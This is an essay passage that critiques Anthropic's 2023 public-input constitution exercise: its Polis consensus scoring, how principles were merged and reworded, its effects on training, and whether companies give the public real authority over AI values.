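*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

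$$\text{consensus}(s)=\Pr(\text{agree}\mid \text{group A})\times\Pr(\text{agree}\mid \text{group B})$$

The cut-off was 0.723. In the raw data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If everyone in A and 60 per cent of B had agreed with a statement, it would have had 86 per cent support overall but scored 0.60 and failed. Each group could therefore block the other. Smaller minorities could not block anything, and no minority could get a principle adopted if the rest disliked it.

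Letting groups block each other's statements leaves contested questions unresolved. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed because the groups did not agree on them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between the adopted principles for the model to settle. The public thus mostly decided what it already agreed on, leaving the hardest questions to the model and the company that trains it.

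Merging and rewording changed the principles too. The team removed duplicates so that an idea wouldn't gain weight because several people had submitted it. Anthropic admits that keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better and that it isn't sure it chose correctly. The team also turned "AI should be respectful" into an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Under the new wording, a rude response is chosen if the alternative is ruder, even though both would fail the original standard.

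Some adopted principles may have had little effect on the model. During training, a grader model decides which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Participants could not have discovered this by reading the finished constitution. Anthropic's researchers doubted they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so an outside group would struggle to repeat the work.

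The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's version did as well in language and mathematics as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Public input was workable, but nothing obliged Anthropic to use it. Ovadya and colleagues report that one of the public's clauses later helped train a model that Anthropic released. They rate the exercise as arguably level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for merging, changing, and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. A binding commitment to adopt the result could have raised it to level 3.

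Other companies have run their own exercises. Ovadya and colleagues mention OpenAI's grants for experiments in democratic input, Google DeepMind's STELA project and Meta's forums, and call these early efforts imperfect. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for the model's values instead of simply listing principles (Fortune, 2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that its 79 pages never mention the public exercise. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), he praises the document's seriousness but argues that publishing a company's intentions does not give the public any authority over them.

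Anthropic could fairly answer that the 2023 exercise was research and that the company never promised to adopt the results. It was also open about its judgment calls, which allows outsiders to criticise them. But a participant who disliked how the team had merged her statement could only complain, and the company could decide whether to listen. A council that hires an AI mediator can give its residents more than that. Before anyone writes an opinion, it can publish the grounds on which it may refuse their statement and a deadline for explaining any refusal.
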